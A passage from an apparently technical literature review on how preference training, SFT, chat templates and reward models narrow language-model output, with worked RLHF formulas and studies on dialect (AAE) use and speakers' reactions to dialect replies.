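If raters slightly preferred dialect, it would become the more common choice, as the last row shows. The formula has no built-in bias towards standard English.

A reward gap of 0.2 reflects only a slight preference among raters. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that raters choose the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is 55% for this gap. Juzek and Ward found that raters preferred abstracts with more AI-typical words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.1. That gap would multiply the odds of the preferred wording by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by 6.8 at β = 0.05. If the preference is real, this effect helps explain how it could noticeably change a model's vocabulary.

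The gaps that Mire and colleagues measured between AAE and SAE can't go directly into the formula, because they are in standard deviations and the effect depends on the raw gap divided by β.

The penalty also does little to protect an uncommon style. Going from 20% dialect to 3.3% produces a KL divergence of only 0.12. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.012 in reward units, while the average reward rises by 0.033. Dropping an answer that had a 1% chance would add only 0.01 to the divergence. The penalty applies mainly when a model gives answers that the starting model would not give, as Lambert explains, and hardly at all when it stops giving answers that were already rare.

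Still, the ideal model keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula but reach nearly the opposite conclusion for typical settings. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds against the lower-reward one by more than 10⁴³, so a user would never see it.

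### A preference for the familiar

Raters could favour standard replies without any prejudice against dialect, simply because the wording is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, draws on psychological research suggesting that people like text more when they have met similar text before and can process it easily. They use a base model's probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity and write the reward as

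r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α ln π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is how well the answer does its job and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model raises the starting probabilities to a power:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. If the two replies are equally good, odds of 4 to 1 become 4³, or 64 to 1, and the share of dialect falls from 20% to 1.5%. This is equivalent to giving the familiar reply an extra reward of 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.28. The extra reward grows with the initial imbalance, so starting odds of 99 to 1 would become nearly a million to one. Typicality bias should therefore reduce a dialect's share by a larger factor the less often the starting model uses it.

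The bias matters most when many answers are equally good, because the choice between them then depends on familiarity. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road every time.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and the test was whether raters found the more probable one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

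This is strong evidence that raters preferred more probable answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity was the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation. A muddled answer is likely to be both less probable and less helpful, so part of the estimated α may reflect quality rather than familiarity.

The estimates also can't be used directly as the α in the power 1 + α/β, because Zhang and colleagues used log-probabilities per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token gives a power of about 1.03 at β = 0.1, while putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7.

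Even so, the effect on dialect could be large, because small differences per token add up over a whole answer. Elle found a gap in prediction loss of 0.56 nats per token between AAE and SAE questions. Multiplying that by 0.57 suggests a reward gap of 0.32, enough to multiply the odds by about 24 at β = 0.1. This assumes that raters react to AAE as they do to other improbable wording, but a rater who grew up speaking AAE may find it more familiar than a base model's probabilities imply.

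The theory predicts that preference training will move outputs towards whatever was already most probable in the starting model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on general diversity, in tasks such as poems, jokes and simulated conversations, but not on dialect or the range of emotion. They also used it to design verbalized sampling, a prompting method meant to restore variety.

### One reward for everyone

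A single reward model has to average over raters who disagree. Suppose nine raters in ten choose the standard reply 60% of the time, while the tenth speaks the dialect and chooses it only 10% of the time. Overall, raters choose the standard reply 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of the time, which corresponds to the reward gap of 0.2 from the first example. The ideal model would then give the dialect reply about 3% of the time to everyone, including the people who prefer it nine times out of ten.

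Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this for a simplified (linear) reward model. They show that the mismatch between the trained model and what a group wants has a minimum size, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

They also trained reward models on choices by two simulated groups of users, both played by GPT-4, and changed the ratio between the groups.

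| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

At 2 to 1, the reward model was already no better than chance at predicting the minority's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, chat models trained with these rewards beat the original model by the minority's standard 52% of the time when the groups were equal, but only 45% of the time at 10 to 1.

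In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. After RLHF, the model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. Averaging alone does not explain this, because the majority was indifferent to length, so the minority's preference should have decided it. Perhaps longer reviews also tended to be more positive.

This mechanism concerns reward modelling and the preference training that follows. Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews, which involve sentiment, to test whose preference would win. They did not test dialect or whether the range of emotion shrank. The result should also depend on whether the reward model can distinguish the groups. If dialect speakers had rated many replies to prompts in their own dialect, the reward model could have learned to favour dialect for those prompts. Such prompts were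 very rare in the preference data for OLMo-2-7B and Tülu 3, so those models had little chance to learn this.

### Preference collapse

The starting model can outweigh the raters even when the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this for β = 1. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the dialect reply but the starting model gives it only 20% of the time. The ideal model gives it with probability

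(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

The trained model uses dialect in only about a quarter of its replies, even though most raters prefer it. If the starting model had almost never used dialect, the trained model would almost never use it either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

Lowering β gives the raters more influence, but it does not make the model's replies match the split in their preferences. At β = 0.1, the same 60% preference would raise dialect to 94% of replies, leaving 6% for the standard reply that 40% of raters wanted. According to Xiao and colleagues, stopping the training early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the training target is itself biased. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures doesn't remove the bias either.

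They then sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually gave one answer in each pair almost all the probability, while the reward models were much less one-sided. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. This makes the result hard to apply to dialect. One long standard reply can be far more probable than one long dialect reply even if the model often writes in dialect, because each kind has countless possible replies.

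Under preference collapse, preference training would preserve imbalances from SFT or pretraining even when raters want something else. Xiao and colleagues tested how well models match raters' preferences in general, but they did not test dialect or emotion. Their standard of success, matching the split in raters' preferences, is also debatable. If 60% of people want replies in dialect, a model that uses dialect with a random 60% of all people will disappoint many who want it and many who don't.

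### Why training tends towards one peak

GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common situations in which the ideal model concentrates on a narrow set of answers. When β is low and rewards differ slightly, the highest-scoring answers get nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal, as they often are for correct answers in RLVR, training keeps the answers' relative odds the same. A correct answer that started out far more common than another therefore stays far more common, however low β is.

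In their simplest experiment, they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing "1" or "2". Nearly every run ended with the model writing only one of them. Most runs settled on "1", which was more probable at the start, but some settled on "2". The formula cannot explain those runs, because equal rewards should never make the less probable answer become the more probable one. Chance during training must also play a part. If the model happens to write one answer more often early on, it gets more rewards for that answer and repeats it more.

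The effect was much milder in ordinary conversation. Training Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests, using two common reinforcement learning methods and a reward model, reduced semantic diversity from 0.220 to about 0.19 but increased the variety of wording. The average number of meaningfully different answers hardly changed. This was a single training stage on a small model, but it suggests real training can stop well short of the extreme concentration the formula allows.

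For style, the theory predicts that preference training will favour whichever register scores slightly higher, and that RLVR will mostly preserve the relative odds of equally correct answers. Researchers have seen small changes in the RLVR stage of open models, which fits the second prediction. GX-Chen and colleagues tested numbers, chat answers and molecules for drug discovery, but not dialect or emotion.

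### Learning from a few teachers

These theories mainly concern preference training and reinforcement learning, so they can't explain the variety that open models lost during SFT, which was most of the variety they lost on open-ended tasks. SFT instead minimises the KL divergence from the training examples to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving very low probability to anything in those examples. An ideal SFT model would reproduce the full mix of answers it was shown, however narrow that mix is.

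Two training stages that each seem harmless can together make a dialect almost disappear. If only one reply in 500 from the teacher models is in dialect, a student that copies them perfectly will use it equally rarely. Preference training then starts from odds of 499 to 1 against dialect instead of 4 to 1, and a reward gap of 0.2 at β = 0.1 raises them to about 3,700 to 1.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT does not inherently narrow output. They fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured repetition by dividing the probability that two of a model's answers to the same question match by the probability that two people's answers match. Before this training, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers matched more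 often than people's did. With enough human examples, the ratios for all four models came close to 1.

On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions and others less varied. SFT moved both groups towards the human level. SFT with few examples can leave a model too uniform or too varied.

Survey answers and programs are very different from dialect, but if the same pattern holds, SFT should narrow a model's language when its examples are less varied than what the model already writes, and widen it when they are more varied.

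### The chat format as a trigger

A chat model receives each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, argue that models come to associate these markers with a narrow way of answering. They gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks ranging from stories to travel tips. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story prompts, removing it raised the semantic diversity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 0.19 to 0.38.

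Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. With the full template, the models' next-token probabilities were also more concentrated from early in the answer, which suggests that the template fixes the kind of reply before the models have written much.

To test whether the template itself causes this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on the same data with and without a template. The table shows the semantic diversity of the model's stories on three sets of prompts.

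| Training format | Prompt format | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Template | Plain | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The paper concludes that the two plain-prompt set-ups perform about equally well, but this holds only for WritingPrompts. On the other two sets, a model that never saw a template was only slightly more varied than one that always used it. Much of the gain in variety from dropping the template therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training with it and running without it, which may make the model behave more like a base model. The mismatch also lowered the template-trained model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 24% and made it follow format instructions about half as often.

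This mechanism begins in SFT but takes effect whenever someone uses the model. If it applies to dialect and emotion, a chat model should use more of both when it receives a message as plain text, but Yun and colleagues measured only general diversity.

### Where real training differs

Developers set β in different ways. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β automatically to keep the model at a chosen distance from its starting point. A small fixed value is now more common (one open training library uses 0.05), and many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. The Chinese companies behind GLM-5 and recent Kimi models dropped the penalty when training them on long tasks with software tools.

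Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. But training ends long before a model gives only one answer. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0) in which the distance from the starting model rose and then levelled off unevenly. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

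Training can also reward only the replies that the model samples. If a model writes in dialect once in 500 replies and the algorithm samples a handful of answers per prompt, most prompts will never produce a dialect reply to reward. A reward model that gave dialect higher scores would then barely increase its use, although the formula implies a larger increase.

For emotion, there is little evidence about the formula. Soligo and colleagues calmed Gemma using pairs that all favoured the calm answer, so they tested a consistent preference rather than a slight one. Krasitskii and colleagues report an effect of β on summaries that conflicts with the formula, but their result is doubtful. For dialect, the experiment still needed is to train one model several times with different reward gaps and values of β, then measure how often each version replies in dialect.

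The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns from thousands of SAE prompts to answer in polished SAE may also answer AAE prompts that way, even ones no rater saw. This could make a model's replies to dialect speakers less varied even if raters had no bias against their dialect.

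## Does the narrowing come from alignment or from the data?

The narrowing probably comes from both alignment and the data. Base models already have favourite answers, and alignment training makes these answers the default, strengthens them and sometimes replaces them. If most of the narrowness comes from pretraining, better raters and more varied preference data will do little to reduce it.

One position is that alignment training creates the narrowing. If so, a base model should give varied answers however people prompt it, and the trained model may favour answers that the base model did not.

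Another possibility is that alignment reveals and amplifies preferences learned in pretraining. If so, a base model should converge on much the same answers as the aligned model when given the right context, and it should be hard to train a model to give answers that were improbable under the base model.

Others argue that the content of the alignment data matters more than the method. If so, the same method should narrow a model's language with one dataset and widen it with another. This seemed to happen with the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues compared.

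### Alike after the first stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the fullest case for amplification in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They took 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* data and sampled 50 answers to each request at every alignment stage of four open models. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
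|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the answers were already alike after SFT and that later stages added only a little. This describes OLMo 3 well but not Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a similarity score of roughly 0.70 to 0.72 as typical of answers with different ideas. By that standard, the smaller Tülu model's answers were hardly repetitive after SFT, and nearly all the excess similarity appeared at DPO.

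The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT were mostly the same ones after DPO and RLVR (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99), so the later stages seem to have intensified an existing pattern. The comparison included no base models, so it cannot show whether SFT created that pattern or revealed it.

### Teaching a model to write metaphors

To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on 950 general examples that contained no metaphor requests, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They also excluded images that might influence the result, such as rivers. Then they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic.

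For most topics, the model clearly favoured one image, such as a river for time. No example had taught it these preferences, so they probably came from pretraining. Further versions of the model each had one extra example per topic, which used either an image the model already produced or an implausible one from food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon".

The table shows how often the favourite image appeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Their main runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and gave similar results.

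| Topic and favourite image | Format examples only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

A single example made the model's favourite image more common on four of the five topics, but the food images never appeared in the output. In the LoRA runs, adding the model's sixth most frequent image to the training set raised its share of the metaphors to only 1% to 12%. The model learned to use the sandwich image only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

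Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their results support a weaker claim, that an implausible metaphor is harder to teach than a familiar one but still easy. Seven copies were enough, which is less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never occur in the alignment data. This reply is partly convincing, especially because training repeated each example about 14 times.

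The last column of the table shows that adding one food metaphor per topic reduced the favourite's share on all five topics, by 47 percentage points for nostalgia. The paper does not pursue this result, but it suggests that unusual examples may make a model rely less on its favourite even if it never copies them. That is in tension with the paper's suggestion that more varied SFT data might not help directly. The average drop was smaller with LoRA, from 39% to 32%, and someone should repeat the runs before relying on the result.

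### Base models that answer like assistants

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without training them further. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models compared time to a wide range of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river. OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

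Time was the extreme case. Llama's favourites for the other four topics had shares of between 21% and 51%.

Like the friendly greeting, example metaphors affected how varied the base model's answers were. After three well-known metaphors, Llama chose a river 82% of the time. After three less conventional ones, it chose a river only 27% of the time, and 71% of its answers were spread across 26 other images.

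These results rule out the strongest version of the claim that alignment creates narrowing, at least for metaphors, since a few words of prompt were enough to produce it in a base model. But alignment is still responsible for much of the narrowing. A base model can continue a text in many ways, and alignment training makes the helpful assistant's reply the one that every user gets. If a model converges mainly when it writes as an assistant, then alignment narrows what users see by making that mode the default, even if the favourite metaphors predate alignment. Yun and colleagues' experiments with chat templates fit this reading, because removing the template made chat models' output more varied.

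Training also changed some of the most common images. In the main LoRA experiment, Llama still used a river for time and a shadow for doubt, but it switched from a time machine to a photograph for nostalgia, from a bridge to a map for language, and from a light to a compass for hope. Pretraining seems to provide a set of conventional images, and later training helps determine which one the model uses most.

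Recent base models have also probably been trained on a lot of chatbot text, which makes it harder to separate the effects of alignment from those of the data. "Sure! Happy to help." is typical chatbot language, so the prompt may elicit the habits of earlier aligned models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other models. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help to separate the two sources.

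The study covers five topics, fine-tunes one small model, and examines ideas rather than dialect. Models can converge on a metaphor for time by choosing the same word, but dialect affects the grammar of a whole reply. It is also unclear how pretraining leads models to favour certain images. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict convergence.

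### A null result from four pairs

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, goes further and concludes that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". The paper covers 17 models, 13 of them released and four small ones that Mahapatra trained. Each wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts, on subjects such as remote work and climate change. A program counted 24 features, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of pretraining text, then averaged the ratios. An average of 1 would mean the features were as common as in that sample.

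Only four base models had a tuned partner in the study.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra takes this to mean that alignment does not make the style worse. However, the lack of significance shows only that chance could explain the differences, not that alignment has no effect. To show that, the study would need confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a meaningful effect, and it gives none.

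The measure makes a real effect hard to detect. Tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, and headers alone account for roughly 87 of its average ratio of 104.6. The reference rate for "delve into" implies only about 18 uses in 30 million tokens. With ratios this erratic, a test across 24 features would miss even large changes. The paper does not name the test it used. The Mistral comparison also pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned model.

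The average is even less suited to finding losses, which a study of narrowing needs to detect. If a model stopped using semicolons altogether, its semicolon ratio would fall from 1 to 0, but the average would drop by only 0.04.

Mahapatra's explanation is more useful than the null result. Essay prompts call for formal, structured prose, which has more headings and lists than most web pages, and a model that has started a list tends to continue it. Some of the apparent AI style may therefore be the style of essays, and human essays written from the same 15 prompts would have been a fairer baseline. Base Llama 3.1 8B already used "delve into" at about 178 times the reference rate, which also suggests that alignment is not the only source of the style.

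### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

Story clichés are a harder test of the amplification view, because some of them are rare in human writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further guidance. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and half had a lighthouse.

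They then looked for the words in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives uses per million words. The post-training column covers the stories in OLMo 3's alignment data.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
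| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |

The names are much more common in the alignment data than in the pretraining data ("Elara" is 90 times as common), which supports the view that alignment data determines what a model favours. But the data does not fully explain why "lighthouse" and "keeper" became so common in the models' fiction. "Lighthouse" was only about twice as common in the alignment stories as in the pretraining ones, and "keeper" was less common, so something in training must have made the models use both words more.

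Of the 78,958 alignment stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose at each training stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data (counting only preferred answers) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, though most of the stories containing these words were in the SFT data.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety may contribute to the narrowing. Many of the alignment stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult material. If training teaches a model to avoid both, a gentle tale about a lighthouse may be among the safest options left. Safety training would then narrow fiction directly, but they leave this question for future work.

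Hamilton and Mimno counted words and did not retrain any models, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far in calling the study an end-to-end attribution of the cliché to its source documents. Much alignment data comes from other models, so the stories about Elias could reflect a habit those models already had, as well as pass it on to new ones. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories would test whether they contribute to the cliché. An easier test would be to have the base model write a story after "Sure! Happy to help." and check whether it includes a lighthouse.

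### Training against a model's leanings

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that alignment can easily reverse a preference, not just amplify it. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of six such value differences, then trained fresh copies towards the other.

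With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions before finishing one pass through the training data, even when the starting model leaned the other way. This preference carried over to answers in the models' own words. RLHF and DPO produced defaults in the same way.

This result probably differs from the sandwich metaphor result because every example in this experiment pushed in one direction, whereas Fortier and colleagues added a handful of odd examples to a large neutral set. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already a chat model, so the result shows that training can override a model's existing tendency, but not that it can override one that comes specifically from pretraining.

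Dierking and colleagues also tested a model's default separately from its abilities. As training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Training them only to recognise the two sides restored much of this ability and left the default mostly in place. A strong default can therefore damage an ability, but a model can also have both. Chat models do encode differences in dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, a simple classifier could tell from the activations of nine tuned models whether a question was in AAE or SAE, with at least 99% accuracy.

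The effect of model size is another reason to doubt that alignment only reveals what was already in the base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. An AI judge labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. Stories from larger base models were more varied than those from smaller base models, but among tuned models, variety generally fell with size.

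Springer and colleagues blame narrow training examples, which a larger model can fit more closely. In their own SFT runs, the models that fitted the examples best were the least varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Amplification could also explain the result if larger base models have stronger favourites in assistant mode. This test can't establish whether they do, because its base models only continued a story opening. Repeating the metaphor test on base models of different sizes could settle the question.

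### Preferences inside the reward model

Pretraining and reward may not be the separate forces described so far, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

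Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group favoured words about relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave such words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and levelled off without closing. Across runs with different amounts of data, offsetting the difference took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

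This is good causal evidence because only the starting model changed. But the runs began from instruction-tuned versions, so some of the inherited preference may come from the companies' own alignment training. The tests also used one-word answers about values, which are very different from dialect or tone.

If style works the same way, pretraining affects the result twice, through the chat model's initial probabilities and through the reward, and preference data would have to overcome both. For AAE this is still a guess, because the reward models in *The Dialect Tax* scored single AAE words slightly higher, even though base models assign lower probability to AAE text.

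### Which findings conflict?

Most of the findings fit an account in which pretraining gives a model a stock of likely answers, SFT makes the assistant's way of answering the default, and the examples and rewards then make some answers more likely and others less likely. An answer the model already tends to give needs less support in the data than an unlikely one.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) disagrees less with Fortier and colleagues than it seems to about which training stage most reduces variety. It names DPO as the main cause of uniform answers in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, but its results show that SFT and DPO contributed almost equally. For each of 200 questions, it sorted ten answers into groups by the words they shared. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. DPO stands out only in the share of questions where all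 ten answers fell into one group, which rose from 1.5% to 4.0%. Zephyr also lost far less variety at SFT than Olmo 3 did, as one would expect if a stage's effect depends on its data.

Two conflicts in the evidence are real. The claim that SFT cannot introduce a preference is false as a general rule, given Dierking and colleagues' findings and how few copies the sandwich needed. Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment plays no part also contradicts the stage-by-stage evidence on style. Kou and colleagues kept the chat template fixed and compared models before and after DPO. After DPO, all ten model families matched a user's informal style less, and nine matched British spelling less. Neither the essay genre nor a change of prompt can explain these declines.

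Whether the narrowing comes from alignment or from the data also depends on the kind of language. Kou and colleagues measured how much replies to a dialect message differ from replies to its SAE version, as a share of the difference between the two messages. For OLMo-2-7B and British spelling, this share was 17% in the base model, 12% after SFT and 6% after DPO, so alignment removed about two thirds of the matching. For AAE, the share was 2% in the base model and close to zero after SFT, so alignment had little matching to remove. The order of the varieties by prestige was also largely the same before and after training.

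The low use of AAE therefore mostly comes from the base model. So does the American slant of chat models' English, which is about as strong as in their pretraining corpora. Emotion is the clearest counterexample. The OLMo base model put far more anger into its *New Yorker* stories than human authors did, so its training data alone cannot explain why the final model put in far less.

### An experiment for dialect

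To answer this question for dialect, researchers would have to retrain a model several times, changing only the dialect in the preference data. Work on reward models shows this kind of edit is practical. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding a suspect feature, such as jargon or vagueness, to rejected answers and leaving the preferred answers unchanged. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' excess preference for all five features tested.

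Kou and colleagues have come closest to doing this for dialect. They repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs in which an AAE or Singlish reply was preferred to a standard English version of the same reply. Control runs received the same number of extra pairs in standard English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 dialect pairs had no detectable effect on the features they held back for testing. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, replies matched the user's dialect more in all four runs.

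So the content of preference data can change how much dialect a model uses, but the change is very hard to produce, as the amplification view predicts for a way of writing that the starting model rarely uses. These results do not show that the original preference data suppressed dialect, because no run added pairs in which the standard version was preferred. The starting checkpoint also used so little AAE that DPO could hardly have reduced it.

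In a decisive version, researchers would first train a model on SFT examples by AAE speakers so that it regularly answers AAE messages in AAE. They would then run DPO on copies of that model, using the same requests and the same number of pairs each time.

| Dialect pairs in the preference data | Use of AAE if the method itself narrows | Use of AAE if the content decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies in AAE, the more helpful one preferred | Falls | Stays about the same |
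| Same reply in AAE and SAE, SAE preferred | Falls | Falls |
| Same reply in AAE and SAE, AAE preferred | Rises little or falls | Rises |

A separate prediction of the amplification view is that pairs favouring SAE would shift the model much further than the same number favouring AAE. Varying the number of pairs would show how large that asymmetry is. Each version would need several training runs, because the gains in Kou and colleagues' four runs with 60,000 pairs ranged from 0.023 to 0.090. On the same scale, British spelling was at 0.17 in the larger base model.

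## Should a model answer in the user's dialect, and can it be trained to?

A model should understand a user's dialect, but whether it should reply in that dialect depends on the person and the occasion. In the experiments so far, AAE speakers mostly preferred a chatbot that wrote SAE. Developers can train a model to write in a dialect, but the result may sound less like natural speech than like ordinary chatbot prose with dialect grammar added.

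### How speakers react to dialect replies

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 written conversations between a user and someone in a role such as doctor or teacher. Three language models rewrote the second speaker's lines with a low, medium or high amount of AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and still used it often then rated these versions and one in SAE.

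The SAE version scored best on every characteristic, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE rose. The versions with the most AAE respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn on average, and Finch and colleagues think this made them exaggerated and offensive. Raters also noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions specified a middle-aged African American woman.

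With speech, by contrast, eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard one, and rated it highest with SAE wording. With a little AAE in the wording, it still beat the standard voice on warmth and overall preference. The groups were small, but speakers may like a chatbot that sounds like them and still dislike seeing their accent spelled out.

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, ran a much larger experiment with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept help from a simulated AI agent or answer alone. The agent offered a friendly, moderately confident phrase without revealing its answer, so participants could judge it only by its language. Each participant was shown one agent that used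 SAE and one that used their own variety.

The table shows which agent did better, with the size of the difference in standard deviations.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the agent's help | SAE (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | SAE (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | SAE (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Less frustration | SAE (0.21) | SAE (0.25) |
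| Feeling of connection | No clear difference | Queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | SAE (0.44) | No clear difference |

(The abstract states that both groups relied more on the SAE agent, but the difference for queer slang speakers was not statistically significant.)

Participants' comments varied more than these averages suggest. One AAE speaker liked the AAE agent because her answers "felt more like me talking". Another objected to an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". A third thought the agent didn't know how to speak "proper English". GPT-4 had written the AAE phrases, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five checkers identified as AAE, which may have favoured phrases that exaggerated the dialect.

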